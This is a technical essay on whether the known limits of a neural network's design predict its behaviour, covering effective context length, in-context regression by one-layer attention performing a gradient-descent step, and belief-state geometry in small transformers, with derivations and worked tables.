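Language models accept more text than they can handle well. *AI-native Memory* (2024) reports a definition by Hsieh and colleagues, who counted a context length as effective if the model outperformed a fixed baseline, the small model Llama 2, at that length. By that standard, GPT-4 could use 64,000 of its advertised 128,000 tokens, and ChatGLM, which advertised the same length, could use only 4,000. A stronger baseline would have lowered both figures.

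More recent tests show the same gap. MiniMax-Text-01 has an advertised limit of four million tokens, yet in *LongBench Pro* (2026) it scored below most models with a limit of 128,000. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths of up to a million tokens. Including the lengths above 128,000 moved seven models at least two places in the ranking.

In one common kind of test, the relevant sentence is hidden in a long text. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes results from one such test, NoLiMa. As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 17.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.6% to 4.0% for Qwen3-4B. On another test in the same comparison, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. Adjusting how the model represents token positions raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens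 to 29.1%. The amount of context a model can use therefore varies with the task and with how it represents positions, even when it accepts the same number of tokens.

We can't infer how many tokens a model is using from a score that falls as contexts get longer. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from their input. Most models solved about 25–35% of the tasks with the shortest contexts and 5–10% of those with contexts above 32,000 tokens. The paper points out that more material is harder to learn from, so some of the decline would occur even in a model that attended to everything.

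Changing a distant token and observing the output gives a more direct measurement. Suppose a coin predictor has a context of ten symbols, and an experimenter changes the oldest from tails to heads. The optimal forecast of heads rises by 1/12, or about 0.083. If the network's forecast never changes, the network isn't using that symbol.

Suppose that only the last three symbols affect the network's forecasts, although its design allows it to use ten. Even a perfect match to the optimum for $k=3$ would not show that three is the network's limit. Its use of only three symbols is part of the behaviour that needs explaining, and treating it as the constraint would again put only the observed behaviour in the feasible set. To use $k=3$ as a limit, a theorist needs separate evidence that the network could not have used more symbols, for instance from training it again with larger rewards for remembering.

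### What the design does not contain

Some constrained-optimality accounts need quantities that appear nowhere in a network's design, such as a penalty on computation. A standard language model performs the same work in every layer whether or not the result is useful, so relying on fewer layers saves no computation. The nearest equivalent is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers usually add during training. Csordás and colleagues note that it discourages later layers from making larger contributions. Its strength is recorded, but no formula converts it into a penalty on layers or stored facts. A theorist who wants a penalty on complexity has to fit one to the network's behaviour.

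The design also doesn't determine how much capacity a particular task gets. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, so that only one token in eight was useful. When each useful fact was presented 100 times, the amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a factor of 20. In the seven-billion-parameter example, that would reduce 147 million biographies to about 7 million. When they put a special token in front of the useful text, the amount fell only by half, which would leave about 74 million. The share of capacity that went to the biographies therefore differed tenfold, even though the design and the number of parameters were the same. A small network trained on one task avoids much of this problem, since no other task uses its parameters.

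The third quantity is the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers. Each token it writes goes back in as input, and the whole network runs again. A 64-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out up to 64,000 layer steps in sequence, although only the chosen token returns to the first layer. Hu, Zhou and Zhang found that models trained to reason at length had about the same effective depth as the models they came from, and attribute the reasoning models' better results to longer text. Depth therefore limits a whole answer much less than it limits a single token, and how much less depends on when the model stops writing.

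Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, studied this as a form of resource rationality. Each problem listed 3 to 16 on/off variables and the results of several trials. Two of the variables determined the outcome by a stated rule, and the model had to find the pair. It could check one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials, eliminating the pairs each one ruled out.

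The models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and moved towards striking pairs out as the number of variables grew. They struck out pairs less when the rule required exactly one member of the pair to be on than when it required both. Striking out is also less effective under the exactly-one rule. With 16 variables, half of them on, a positive outcome leaves 64 of the 120 pairs under that rule, compared with 28 when both members must be on. The models also wrote more when there were more variables or more trials.

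Hu, Roshan and Varma conclude that resource rationality emerged without any explicit reward for saving computation. The change of method is suggestive, but the experiment didn't test whether the models struck the best balance between accuracy and effort. Nobody set a penalty per token or derived the best length of reasoning beforehand, and the relative effort assigned to the two methods is part of the interpretation. Almost any procedure also needs more text for a larger problem. The best statistical model of the choice between methods, which used the number of pairs and trials, left much of that choice unexplained, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of only 0.16. Another language model classified the methods, and its labels matched human labels in 86% of a sample.

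An experimenter can turn the length of reasoning into a nominal resource by capping it. Hu, Roshan and Varma did this in its simplest form by telling some models to give only the final answer, and accuracy quickly fell to near chance or zero as the problems grew. Anyone who knows the design can then calculate, before seeing an answer, the most computation it could use. Otherwise, the amount is known only after the model has stopped.

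## Can a known architecture yield a prediction with nothing left to fit?

At least one known architecture yields a prediction with no parameter left to fit to the network's behaviour. A network with a single layer of simplified attention can learn linear regression, the task of predicting an output as a weighted sum of inputs, from examples in its context. The layer is simple enough that *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) could prove what the best possible version of it computes. This constrained optimum is far from the unconstrained one.

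### The task and the layer

For each sequence, a computer draws $d$ hidden coefficients, $w=(w_1,\dots,w_d)$, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then produces $n$ examples. Each has an input $x_i$, which is a list of $d$ numbers from the same bell curve, and an output

$$y_i=w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $s$. The network receives the examples and a new input $x$ and has to predict the corresponding output, with squared error as the penalty. Since the coefficients change with every sequence, the network can't store them in its weights and has to estimate them from the examples.

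Standard attention scores every earlier token against the current one, then applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Linear self-attention skips the softmax and uses the raw scores. Each example is one token, $v_i=(x_i,y_i)$, and the layer's prediction is

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u\cdot v_i)\,(v_i^{\top}Mx).$$

Training can adjust only entries of the list $u$ and the matrix $M$. The first factor is what example $i$ contributes, and the second is that example's score against the new input.

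### Why one layer cannot do ordinary regression

The unconstrained optimum for this task is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients as

$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+sI)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

Here $X$ has one row for each example, $y$ lists the outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. The exponent $-1$ denotes a matrix inverse, the counterpart of dividing by a number. Without noise (the limit as $s$ goes to zero), the formula becomes ordinary least squares and recovers $w$ exactly from $d$ examples.

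The layer cannot divide. Each example enters the layer's prediction through the product of two weighted sums of that example's entries. The layer's estimate of the coefficients can therefore contain only products of two inputs, products of an input and an output, and squared outputs.

The problem arises even with a single coefficient. Given the noiseless examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), least squares divides $\sum x_iy_i=15$ by $\sum x_i^2=5$ and gets the correct coefficient, 3. Doubling every number gives (2, 6) and (4, 12). The coefficient is still 3, but every term available to the layer is four times as large. A layer that estimated 3 from the original examples must therefore estimate 12 from the doubled ones. No setting of its weights gets both right, so longer training can't fix the error.

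### The best a single layer can do

Mahankali and colleagues prove that every layer with the lowest possible loss makes the prediction

$$\hat y=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

for one particular positive number $\eta$. This is one step of gradient descent, the method of repeatedly moving an estimate in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For the squared error $\tfrac12\sum(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$, that direction at $w=0$ is $\sum y_ix_i$, and $\eta$ is the size of the step.

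Two symmetries in the data explain the result. First, reversing the signs of the coefficients and the noise gives an equally likely sequence. This reverses the sign of every output and of the right answer, but products of two inputs and squared outputs stay the same. These terms can only add error, so the best layer gives them no weight and keeps only a matrix multiplied by $\sum y_ix_i$. Second, no direction in the space of inputs is special, so the best matrix must treat all directions alike, which leaves a single number to determine.

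The theorem gives $\eta$ as a ratio of two averages. For this task we can work it out explicitly. Write $g=\sum y_ix_i$, so the layer's estimate of the coefficients is $\eta g$. Its expected squared error on the noise-free target $w\cdot x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}|w-\eta g|^2=\mathbb{E}|w|^2-2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot g]+\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}|g|^2.$$

The first average is $d$. The second is $nd$, because $w\cdot g$ is the sum of $n$ terms $(w\cdot x_i)^2$, each averaging $d$, plus noise that averages zero. For the third, we average over the coefficients and the noise first, which turns $|g|^2$ into a sum of $(x_i\cdot x_j)^2$ over all pairs of examples plus $s|x_i|^2$ for each example. When $i=j$, the squared product averages $d(d+2)$, and otherwise it averages $d$. So

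$$\mathbb{E}|g|^2=n\,d(d+2)+n(n-1)\,d+n\,s\,d=nd\,(n+d+1+s).$$

The error is lowest at

$$\eta=\frac{1}{n+d+1+s},\qquad\text{where it equals}\qquad \frac{d\,(d+1+s)}{n+d+1+s}.$$

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) gives the same step size for the noise-free case, but writes it as $n/(n+d+1)$ because it averages over the examples instead of summing them.

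With ten coefficients and no noise, the formulas give an error of 10 for a predictor that ignores the examples and always answers zero.

| Examples | Best step size | Error of the constrained optimum | Error of the unconstrained optimum | Error with step size $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 | 6.88 | 5.00 | 22.00 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 5.24 | 0 | 11.00 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 3.55 | 0 | 5.50 |
| 40 | 0.020 | 2.16 | 0 | 2.75 |
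| 100 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.10 |

The last column shows a natural alternative, a layer that averages $y_ix_i$ over the examples. With ten examples, this does worse than always answering zero. "The network performs gradient descent" is therefore too vague as a prediction, and the account is precise only because it specifies the step size.

With ten examples, the layer's minimum loss is 5.24, just as the coin predictor's is 0.20. A trained layer that reliably scores below 5.24 doesn't match the stated architecture or data, and one that scores above it has missed the optimum.

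### One change to the design

A known architecture is also useful because the theorist can change one component and derive a new optimum. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, do this for a layer that replaces negative scores with zero, an operation called ReLU. With one restriction on the weights and no noise, the best such layer has the same form, but its step size is

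$$\eta=\frac{1}{\tfrac12(n-1)+d+2}.$$

With ten coefficients and ten examples, the best step rises from 0.048 to 0.061. The same kind of calculation as before gives an expected error of

$$d\left(1-\frac{n}{2(d+2)+n-1}\right),$$

or 6.97, compared with 5.24 for the linear layer. An engineer could train both layers and check the two errors and the two step sizes.

### What trained layers do

The main experimental evidence came before the theorem. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) first wrote down weights that make a linear self-attention layer perform one step of gradient descent. This showed that a layer could perform this step, but not that doing so was the best use of a layer. They then trained layers from random starting weights, usually with ten coefficients, ten noise-free examples and inputs spread evenly between −1 and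 1.

On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layers and gradient descent made almost the same predictions and had the same loss. Their predictions also changed in almost the same way when the new input changed. A different calculation might have produced the same predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. After they corrected for an arbitrary scaling factor, the trained weights matched the ones they had written down, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged.

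They did tune the step size, by searching for the value with the lowest error on 10,000 training tasks. This sounds like a free parameter, but they tuned it to the correct answers and not to the network's predictions. The search was a numerical way of finding the constrained optimum, and we can replace it with a calculation. Their evenly spread inputs are not the same in every direction, but swapping two inputs or reversing the sign of one leaves the distribution unchanged, which is all the symmetry argument needs. The best step size is then

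$$\eta=\frac{15}{9+5(n+d-2)},$$

which is 5/33, or about 0.15, for their usual set-up.

A more demanding comparison uses data unlike the training data, because a constrained optimum should also fail in specific ways. If an experimenter doubles every input in the Gaussian task with ten coefficients and ten examples, a good regression method would still find the coefficients exactly, but the single layer's step would be far too large. Its expected error should jump from 5.24 to 192, although always answering zero would give an error of only 40. When von Oswald and colleagues widened the range of inputs in their own task, the trained layer's loss rose steeply and stayed equal to that of gradient descent with the original step size. This would not be expected if the layer had learned regression in general.

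The formula has no adjustable parts, so it matters little that the match came before the theorem. But the early match can't show that the theorists would have chosen gradient descent before seeing any trained layer. Better evidence of this comes from conditions they worked out mathematically, which an experimenter can set up afterwards.

### Does training reach the optimum?

The prediction still relies on the auxiliary assumption that training finds the best weights. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) prove this for an idealised kind of training, with unlimited data, infinitely small adjustments, and starting weights of a particular form that are not too large. With ten coefficients and ten examples, the overall scale of the starting weights must be below about 0.55. Under these conditions, training always reaches the lowest possible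 loss, even though the loss surface is not a simple bowl. Real training takes finite steps and often starts from other weights, so the theorem makes the assumption plausible but doesn't guarantee it for a particular run.

Zhang and colleagues also work out what happens when the number of examples changes after training. Their layer divides the sum over examples by the number of examples, whereas the layer in Mahankali and colleagues' theorem only adds them up. During training this makes no difference, because the weights can absorb a constant factor. It makes a large difference afterwards. For a layer trained on ten noise-free examples with ten coefficients, the expected errors are:

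| Examples at test | Layer that divides | Layer that only adds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| 20 | 3.99 | 5.01 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 18.16 |

The dividing layer improves with more examples but levels off at 2.74, because its weights still correct for having only ten. The adding layer takes larger steps as the number of examples grows and eventually does worse than answering zero. Both are single layers with the same optimum on the training task, so a theorist who knew the depth and width but not whether the layer divides could not predict which of these would happen on longer inputs.

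### Changing the data

The environment is as important as the architecture. Suppose some inputs vary more than others. Ahn and colleagues show that the best single layer then performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which takes steps of different sizes in different directions. If direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, the best multiplier for the averaged gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

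For two inputs with variances of 4 and 1, and ten examples, the multipliers are 0.20 and 0.63. The layer should therefore take a step about 3.1 times as large in the direction that varies less. As the number of examples grows, the ratio approaches 4, which would fully compensate for the difference in variance.

The prediction of 3.1 assumes that the hidden coefficients vary equally in every direction. Mahankali and colleagues study coefficients that are larger in directions where the inputs vary less, so that each direction has the same influence on the output. The ratio should then be exactly 4 for any number of examples. The correct prediction depends on how the experimenter drew the coefficients, which is on record.

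Changing the outputs should have a much smaller effect. Mahankali and colleagues prove that the best layer still performs one step of gradient descent for linear regression when a non-linear function, such as another neural network with random weights, generates the outputs. Their proof requires that rotating the inputs leave the distribution of functions unchanged, and that each function be as likely as its negative. Only the step size may change, and its value is constrained.

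For example, let the output be +1 if $w\cdot x$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The averages are now $2n/\pi$ and $nd+2n(n-1)/\pi$, and the best step size is

$$\eta=\frac{1}{n-1+\pi d/2}.$$

With ten coefficients and ten examples, this is 0.040 instead of 0.048. The prediction follows from the architecture, because a single layer can't represent a method for classification, however useful it would be. It is still surprising, since one might expect a network trained on yes-or-no answers to learn such a method. If a layer used anything other than $\sum y_ix_i$ on this task, then either it had not reached the optimum or it was not the layer in the theorem.

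### Two layers are not two steps

Von Oswald and colleagues tested deeper networks and found that they generally did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Extending the result by counting one step for each layer, so that five layers perform five steps, therefore sets too low a limit on what the networks can do.

Gradient descent is the best method for one layer, but two steps of it use only some of what two layers can compute. A layer's output multiplies together three token vectors (two copies of an example and one of the new input). A second layer multiplies three such results, so two layers can produce terms with nine factors, while two steps of gradient descent use terms with at most five.

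von Oswald and colleagues described the deeper networks with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps to make the remaining problem easier. It matched a five-layer network almost perfectly, but only after they had tuned ten additional parameters. Those parameters make the match weaker evidence than the one-layer result, and GD++ entered the explanation because ordinary gradient descent had fallen short.

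Ahn and colleagues have since provided some of the missing theory. If each layer's weights are restricted so that the layer can't transform the inputs, a network with $L$ layers performs exactly $L$ preconditioned steps. They identify the form of the optimum for two such layers with symmetric weights and inputs that vary equally. For more layers, they prove only that weights of a certain form come arbitrarily close to a critical point, where small changes to the weights don't affect the loss. They show that there can be several critical points, and a critical point need not have the lowest loss.

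They also trained three-layer networks on five inputs with unequal variances. The loss fell almost to zero, and the weights approached the predicted form, in which the steps compensate for the variances, rather than the form for ordinary gradient descent. Training could have produced a different result, so this does test the preconditioning, but it doesn't test gradient descent itself, because the restriction had ruled out every other method before training began. When Ahn and colleagues relaxed the restriction, the trained weights approached a generalised form of GD++.

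Even the number of layers available for regression depends on how the data enter the network. In another experiment, von Oswald and colleagues gave the network inputs and outputs as separate tokens, which is closer to how language models receive text. A two-layer network then matched one step of gradient descent. Its first layer appeared to copy each output next to its input, which left only the second layer for regression. Predicting two steps because the network had two layers would have been wrong.

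A network can also perform more steps of gradient descent by running the same layer again. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* proves that a single layer can perform only one step if it outputs its answer immediately, but that with suitable weights it can perform several if it generates intermediate estimates first.

Some recent work derives an exact optimum for every depth. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) studies a network whose behaviour in its simplified setting depends on a single trained number, $\alpha$. With very long inputs and $T$ layers, the excess error over the unconstrained optimum is

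$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{Z-1}{Z}\,(1-\alpha Z)^{2T}\right],$$

where $Z$ is a quantity above 1 that varies across the data. There is exactly one best $\alpha$ at each depth, and idealised training finds it. For deep networks it approaches 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest values of $Z$. If $Z$ is always 2 or 4, for instance, $\alpha$ approaches 1/3 and each additional layer cuts the excess error to about a ninth. An account like this predicts a whole curve of error against depth with nothing to fit, although it needs a much more specialised network than the one-layer theorem does.

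### Algorithms named after the fact

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) instead trained standard transformers, which combine softmax attention with further non-linear layers, on the same kind of regression task. They varied depth from 1 to 16 layers and width from 16 to 1,024, then looked for the textbook algorithm whose predictions were closest to each network's.

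In noiseless problems with eight coefficients, the algorithm closest to the network's behavior changed with depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, networks with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to ordinary least squares. Akyürek and colleagues call these changes algorithmic phase transitions. They add that gradient descent, though the best match for one-layer networks, was not a close match in absolute terms.

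The pattern fits the idea that shallow networks perform as well as their depth allows, but it is weak evidence for that idea. Nobody had derived the best four-layer transformer for this task and shown that it should resemble ridge regression. Without noise, ridge regression is worse than least squares once there are enough examples, so a theorist has to explain why this departure from the optimum is the best one available. The strength of the ridge penalty was also part of the comparison. If the four-layer networks had been closest to some other algorithm, the same explanation would have applied. Because Akyürek and colleagues chose the best width and number of attention heads separately at each depth, the networks differed in more than depth.

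Their own theory didn't supply the missing limit, because they proved only that certain sizes are sufficient for particular algorithms. One construction for ridge regression needs a width that grows with the square of the number of coefficients, but the trained networks needed less. They came close to ridge regression from a width of 16 with eight coefficients, and from 32 with sixteen. A proof that some size is sufficient doesn't show what a smaller network is unable to do, and a constrained optimum depends on that limit.

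In the same study, Akyürek and colleagues ran a stricter test, using the unconstrained optimum. When the outputs are noisy, the best ridge penalty equals the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients. They varied both variances and trained large networks on each combination. In every case, the penalty that best described the network equaled this ratio. This shows that large networks can come close to the unconstrained optimum on this task, so the limits of small networks matter.

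A network's results can closely match those of an algorithm it is unlikely to use. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) compares a small trained network with gradient descent at fitting a straight line. Four steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 gave a test error similar to the network's, but the network seems too simple to perform four steps.

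### Softmax and larger networks

Language models use softmax attention, so the one-layer theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Much of the theory still omits softmax because linear attention can solve these regression tasks and, as *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes, is easier to analyse.

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that as the number of examples grows, the output of a softmax layer approaches that of a linear layer that divides by the number of examples. In its experiments, linear attention did better at every length, but the margin shrank as the inputs got longer. The linear optimum could therefore serve as an approximate prediction for a softmax layer given many examples, but it would be a poor one for short inputs, where the limits on a single layer have the largest effect.

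*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) studies the softmax layer itself, with several attention heads (separate sets of scores) and several regression tasks at once. It proves that, in idealised training, each task ends up with its own head, which works as the best single head for that task. The solution carries over well to inputs of other lengths but poorly to non-linear tasks.

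*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) derives the error that trained attention should have on a different task, in which the answer depends on one token of the input. Most trained layers matched it, but a few did not, mainly when the signal was weak and the penalty on large weights was small. Restarting those layers near the true solution gave a much lower training loss and a better match with the theory. The lower loss is separate evidence that the first training runs had stopped short of the optimum.

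Large transformers can behave differently from a single layer. Zhang and colleagues prove that the one-layer network fails when the variances of the inputs change, even if its training included many different variances. In their experiments, large non-linear transformers performed better, especially after varied training. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise expect gradient descent to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in general.

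Mahankali and colleagues suggest that small networks may still be informative about large ones, since a language model has to handle many tasks and may have little capacity for each. This is plausible, but a model's design doesn't determine how much capacity each task gets. The one-layer prediction also required the exact distribution of the training data and a complete description of the functions the layer can compute. For a language model, the training distribution is usually unavailable, and nobody has worked out a complete description of the functions it can compute.

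## Do known limits also predict a network's internal representations?

Theorists have predicted the internal representations of small networks in considerable detail, but they had already seen those representations when they worked out the part of the predictions that depends on the networks' limits.

A constrained-optimality account that correctly predicts a network's forecasts can still fail to predict its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, because different calculations can produce the same forecasts. A coin predictor with a three-symbol memory could count the heads or look up each of the eight possible sequences in a table. Both methods give the optimal forecast, but heads-tails-tails and tails-tails-heads lead to the same activations in a network that keeps only the count, and to different ones in a network that uses a table. Constrained optimality doesn't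 determine which method the network uses, so a theorist who wants to predict activations has to add an assumption about the method.

### Belief states

Much of this work uses hidden Markov models, which move between unobserved states and emit a visible token at each step. One of them, Mess3, has three states, A, B and C. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise emits one of the other two tokens with equal probability.

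An ideal observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can work out how probable each state is. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. With three states, we can draw it as a point in a triangle, where the corners represent certainty and the centre represents complete ignorance. (The general name for such a shape, with any number of corners, is a simplex.) Each new token $z$ changes the belief $b$ to

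$$b'=\frac{b\,T^{(z)}}{b\,T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The matrix $T^{(z)}$ contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state and emitting $z$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. For Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this pattern in a trained transformer. They set $x$ to 0.05 and $\alpha$ to 0.85, and trained a four-layer network of width 64 to predict the next token. They then ran every sequence of up to ten tokens through it and used linear regression to map the 64 final-layer activations to the three probabilities. The fractal appeared in the mapped activations, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, which means a typical error of roughly 0.01 to 0.02 in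 each probability.

The map has only 195 adjustable numbers for 88,572 sequences, so the regression could not have produced an arbitrary picture. Shai and colleagues also fitted the map to 20% of the data and found the same pattern in the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

Their other process, Random-Random-XOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Its ideal observer has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Shai and colleagues found the expected geometry in the combined activations of all the layers, but not in any single layer. Distances between the points they recovered matched distances between belief states ($R^2=0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token forecasts (0.31).

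This suggests that the network retains information it will need only later. But the regression fits the map to the belief states, which favours them in the comparison. The combined layers also provide at least 256 activations for only 36 belief states, so a linear map has much more freedom here than in Mess3. Although Shai and colleagues can explain why the final layer might lose some distinctions, the choice of layers is one more thing a theorist can adjust after a failed search.

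The theory of prediction explains why a good predictor needs this information, but not why the information should be represented linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the network could have been optimal without this geometry. The match therefore supports optimal prediction together with an assumption about how training arranges information. The match is also to an unconstrained optimum, since the ideal observer has no computational limits.

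### Adding evidence instead of updating

The exact update needs the previous belief before it can process the next token. A single attention layer cannot work this way, because it combines information from all earlier tokens at once. At position $d$, one attention head adds

$$\sum_{s\le d}A_{d,s}\,v_s$$

to the running total. The value vector $v_s$ carries the information from position $s$, and the attention weight $A_{d,s}$ determines how much of it to add. The weights cannot be negative, and those at each position add up to one.

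In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked how this restriction affects belief states. They trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with many combinations of $x$ and $\alpha$. Each network has an attention stage followed by a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. The activations after the feed-forward block matched the exact belief states, but those between attention and the block formed a different fractal.

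To explain it, they replaced the exact belief, $\Pr(S_d\mid z_1,\dots,z_d)$, with a sum of separate corrections:

$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\big].$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$, and $\pi$ is the observer's belief before seeing any tokens, which is one third for each state. Each bracket is the change in belief that token $z_s$ would justify if the observer had seen no other token.

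For Mess3, a token changes the probability of its own state by $\alpha-\tfrac13$ and changes each of the others by half as much in the opposite direction. Every later step multiplies these changes by $1-3x$, because the hidden state may have moved. With $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, the latest token changes the probability of its own state by +0.267 and each of the others by −0.133, and the multiplier is 0.55.

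| Tokens | Exact belief in A, B, C | Constrained belief in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| A, A | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| A, A, A | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 |
| A, A, B | 0.383, 0.463, 0.154 | 0.427, 0.486, 0.086 |

For the exact version of the last row, we start from the belief after two A's. Allowing for a possible move changes it to 0.554, 0.223 and 0.223. We then multiply these values by each state's probability of emitting B (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2) and rescale them to sum to one. In the constrained version, the probability of state A is 1/3 + 0.267 × (0.3025 + 0.55) − 0.133, where the second term comes from the two earlier tokens and the third from the B.

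The last two rows show a difference that no rescaling can remove. In the constrained version, state C has the same probability after any three tokens that don't include a C. An ideal observer considers C more likely after A, A, B than after A, A, A, because conflicting tokens are weaker evidence against C than consistent ones.

A shorter form of the equation in the paper's main text gives corrections 0.71 times as large at these settings. This shrinks the pattern without changing its shape, so it doesn't affect the comparison with the network.

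### What the equation predicted

If the attention stage carries out this sum, the weight on a given token must fall by a factor of $1-3x$ with each further step. With $x = 0.15$, if position 3 puts a weight of 0.30 on position 2, position 4 should put 0.165 on position 2 and position 5 should put 0.091. The weights should not depend on which tokens appear. Ten tokens have 45 weights on earlier positions. A theorist has to read nine of these from the trained network, and the other 36 follow from those nine and $x$.

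The value vectors for each token should all point in the direction of that token's correction. In the triangle, the vector from position $m$ should equal the correction multiplied by

$$\frac{1-3x}{A_{m+1,m}}.$$

With a measured weight of 0.30, the vector should be 1.83 times as long as the correction. The embedding, the vector that represents a token before attention, should lie along the same line, with a multiplier of

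$$1-\frac{(1-3x)A_{m,m}}{A_{m+1,m}}.$$

In the network that Piotrowski and colleagues examined most closely, with $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, the attention weights decayed as predicted and hardly depended on the tokens. The value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, in the predicted directions. Their lengths also matched the predictions, including a much shorter vector at the first position, where the following position's weight was unusually large. The embeddings matched from the third position onwards. At the first two positions they lay along the predicted line but pointed in the opposite direction, which Piotrowski and colleagues cannot explain.

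They show the agreement in plots but give no overall measure of error. Two directions accounted for 89% of the variation in this network's activations after attention, and a third brought the total to 99%. The equation describes only a two-dimensional pattern, so it leaves some of the variation unexplained. Across their experiments, the pattern matched well for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and grew less accurate further outside that range.

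The ingredients of these predictions came from different places:

| Ingredient | Origin |
|---|---|
| Decay factor $1-3x$ | Calculated from the process |
| Weighted sum with no negative weights | Known from the architecture |
| Each token contributes the correction it would justify alone | Proposed after the first observations |
| Weight on the immediately preceding token | Measured in the trained network |
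| Map from activations to the triangle | Chosen using the trained network |
| Other attention weights, value vectors and embeddings | Calculated from the ingredients above |

Piotrowski and colleagues report that they first saw attention decay at about the rate $1-3x$, which encouraged them to assume that the layer performs the constrained update. An earlier workshop paper, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, likewise describes finding how the fractals form and then connecting this to the equations. The original pattern is therefore not evidence of a successful prediction. The relationships between weights and vectors are better evidence, because the trained network could have violated them, as the first two embeddings did.

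### Is the constrained update a constrained optimum?

Piotrowski and colleagues derived their equation from a restriction on how an attention layer combines tokens and an assumption about what the layer adds. That assumption is not generally optimal. They didn't prove that the equation gives the lowest loss an attention layer can achieve, whereas the theorem for linear attention proves that one step of gradient descent gives the lowest loss for a linear attention layer.

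Adding the corrections counts some evidence twice. Two successive A's partly reflect the same hidden state, so the second provides less new information than the first. With $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, the additive predictor that estimates the state with the lowest squared error has weights that fall by a factor of about 0.47 per step over long sequences, not 0.55. Limiting a predictor to addition is therefore not enough to derive the observed decay. The trained network may still be optimal, since it has a different loss function and its feed-forward block can correct the sum.

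Stronger evidence can also push the constrained sum above 1. At the settings Shai and colleagues used, two A's in a row give state A a constrained "probability" of 1.29. The feed-forward block could compress this into a sensible forecast, but the sum itself cannot be an observer's belief.

The XOR process is a harder case because an earlier bit on its own leaves the probability of every current hidden state unchanged, so all the corrections from earlier tokens are zero. A one-layer network that followed the equation would make no use of earlier tokens and could never predict the third bit. A network could do better if its attention layer passed on both bits and its feed-forward block compared them. The constrained update therefore successfully describes attention on Mess3 over part of its range, but it is not a general formula for the best use of an attention layer.

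### Changing the architecture

If a representation reflects an architecture's limits, training a different architecture on the same data should change the representation predictably. Piotrowski and colleagues made one such comparison by varying the number of attention heads. When $x$ is above one third, the multiplier $1-3x$ is negative. At $x=0.5$, for example, the hidden state changes at every step, so an A makes state A more likely now, less likely at the next step and more likely again after that. The corrections therefore have to alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative.

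Two heads can solve this with value vectors that point in opposite directions, with one head handling even distances and the other odd. The trained two-head networks did this and reproduced the predicted geometry. One-head networks made worse forecasts and represented the beliefs incompletely.

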